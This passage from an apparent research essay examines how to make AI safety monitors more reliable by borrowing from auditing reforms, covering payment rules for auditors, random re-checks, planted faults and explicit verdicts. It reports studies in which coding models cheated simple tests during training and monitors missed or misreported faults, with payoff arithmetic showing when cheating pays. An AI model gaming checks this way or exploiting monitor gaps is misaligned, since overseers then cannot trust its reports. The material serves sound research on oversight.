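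Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled how a government might pay private auditors of AI companies when it can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. They show that paying auditors only when they find something, which they call an Adversarial Incentive, can be self-defeating. The scheme seems efficient because the government doesn't pay for audits that find nothing.

In the model, companies see how careful an auditor is before they decide how to behave. In the cases where auditing matters most, they behave safely under a careful auditor and unsafely under a careless one. The careful auditor therefore deters the conduct it would be paid for catching. The alternative, called Vigilant Incentives, pays every auditor but takes the money back if the government discovers unsafe conduct that the auditor missed. The table shows the auditor's profit if careful work costs an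 extra 1 and the payment is 1.2.

| Payment rule | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catches | −1 | 0 |
| Unless it missed something | 0.2 | 0 |

Auditors do better by being careless under the first rule, while the second rewards careful work as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of that work. Bova and colleagues add that paying auditors for catching problems could tempt them to invent or exaggerate some. Their own rule also has drawbacks, because the government has to find the problems auditors miss, and large payments can lead to auditing that holds companies back when the risks are low.

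This is a mathematical model of firms, not a test of AI monitors. A monitor's nearest equivalent to payment is its reward in training, and the rule would also have to reduce that reward for false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would never miss anything. The model leaves out this penalty because its auditors never accuse a safe company. The model's argument against paying for catches is also weaker when a developer trains a monitor on planted faults, because there is always something to catch.

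### Borrowing from auditing

The remaining measures are closer to the reforms that have changed auditors' behaviour. Researchers have tested them on AI to very different degrees.

| Measure | Version for AI monitors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assignment | Someone other than the developer chooses the monitor, its prompt and its threshold | Only proposed |
| Random re-checks | People review a random sample of verdicts, including passes | Partly tested |
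| Planted problems | Staff mix known faults into ordinary work | Tested on AI, mostly to measure monitors |
| Explicit statement | The monitor must give a conclusion on every case | Partly tested |

Having an outsider assign the auditor was central to the Gujarat experiment, but no published test seems to have tried this with AI monitors. It could matter a great deal, because Shahriar and colleagues found that whoever writes the prompt can change the catch rate by 16 to 25 points. A fair test would let a development team and an outside group each set up a monitor, then run both on the same transcripts with known answers. Some proposals for auditing AI companies leave out this protection. Bova and colleagues describe one by Hadfield and Clark in which companies must hire licensed private regulators. If a company could choose its regulator, it could look for a lenient one.

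Random re-checks have so far mainly measured what monitors miss. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI judge with human review of agents in commercial use, and argues that companies should adjust the quality figures they report to account for problems the judge misses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a judge's errors depend on the transcripts it reads, so an error rate measured on one agent may be wrong for another. It proposes auditing a random sample of each agent's runs, but does not test this with live AI judges.

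These checks take a lot of work when problems are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 logs, the 9,425 that the monitor passed contained 20 problems. A person who re-read 200 of those logs at random would miss all 20 problems about two times in three. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, they would have to read about 1,300 logs.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether re-checks change behaviour, but in models learning to write code, not in monitors, and with an automatic checker instead of people. The models could cheat a simple test, and a stricter check covered about a third of the answers that passed it. When the stricter checks were random, the models still cheated on 36% to 56% of answers late in training. When the checks focused on problems where few answers had passed, cheating fell almost to zero with about half as many checks.

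The rewards help explain why random checks failed. An answer that passed the basic test earned 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a cheat caught by the stricter check earned −2.5. With a one-in-three chance of being caught, cheating still earned about 1.5 on average, more than failing honestly. The penalty would have had to be much larger for random checks to work. Random checks are still useful for estimating error rates, because targeted checks produce a biased sample.

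Testing a monitor on planted problems is easier than testing it on real ones, but it can make the monitor look better than it is. On the same 42 circuit designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Tests also need a clean copy of each case. One of Mohammadi's judges saw only the agent's final reply and flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left no trace in it, but it flagged the clean versions just as often, so those flags don't show that it detected the faults.

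Auditors may take more care when they expect their work to be re-checked, but testing a monitor with planted problems won't make it more careful if it doesn't learn from the results. Developers would have to use those results to retrain or replace it. Planted problems could also show whether human reviewers dismiss correct flags, as some did with Anthropic's faulty training environments.

An explicit statement prevents software from treating a refusal or a missing report as a pass. In Golchin and Wetter's study, models reported themselves much more often when they had to use a reporting tool, but they also filed reports when nothing was wrong. A form that asks the monitor to confirm that everything is in order could make it slightly more lenient. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, the share of flaws that models caught was 3.5 points lower when they were asked to verify that code followed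 the guidelines than when they were given a neutral prompt.

Requiring the monitor to name the problem makes its report easier to check. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Counting only its verdicts would have greatly overstated how many faults it had identified.
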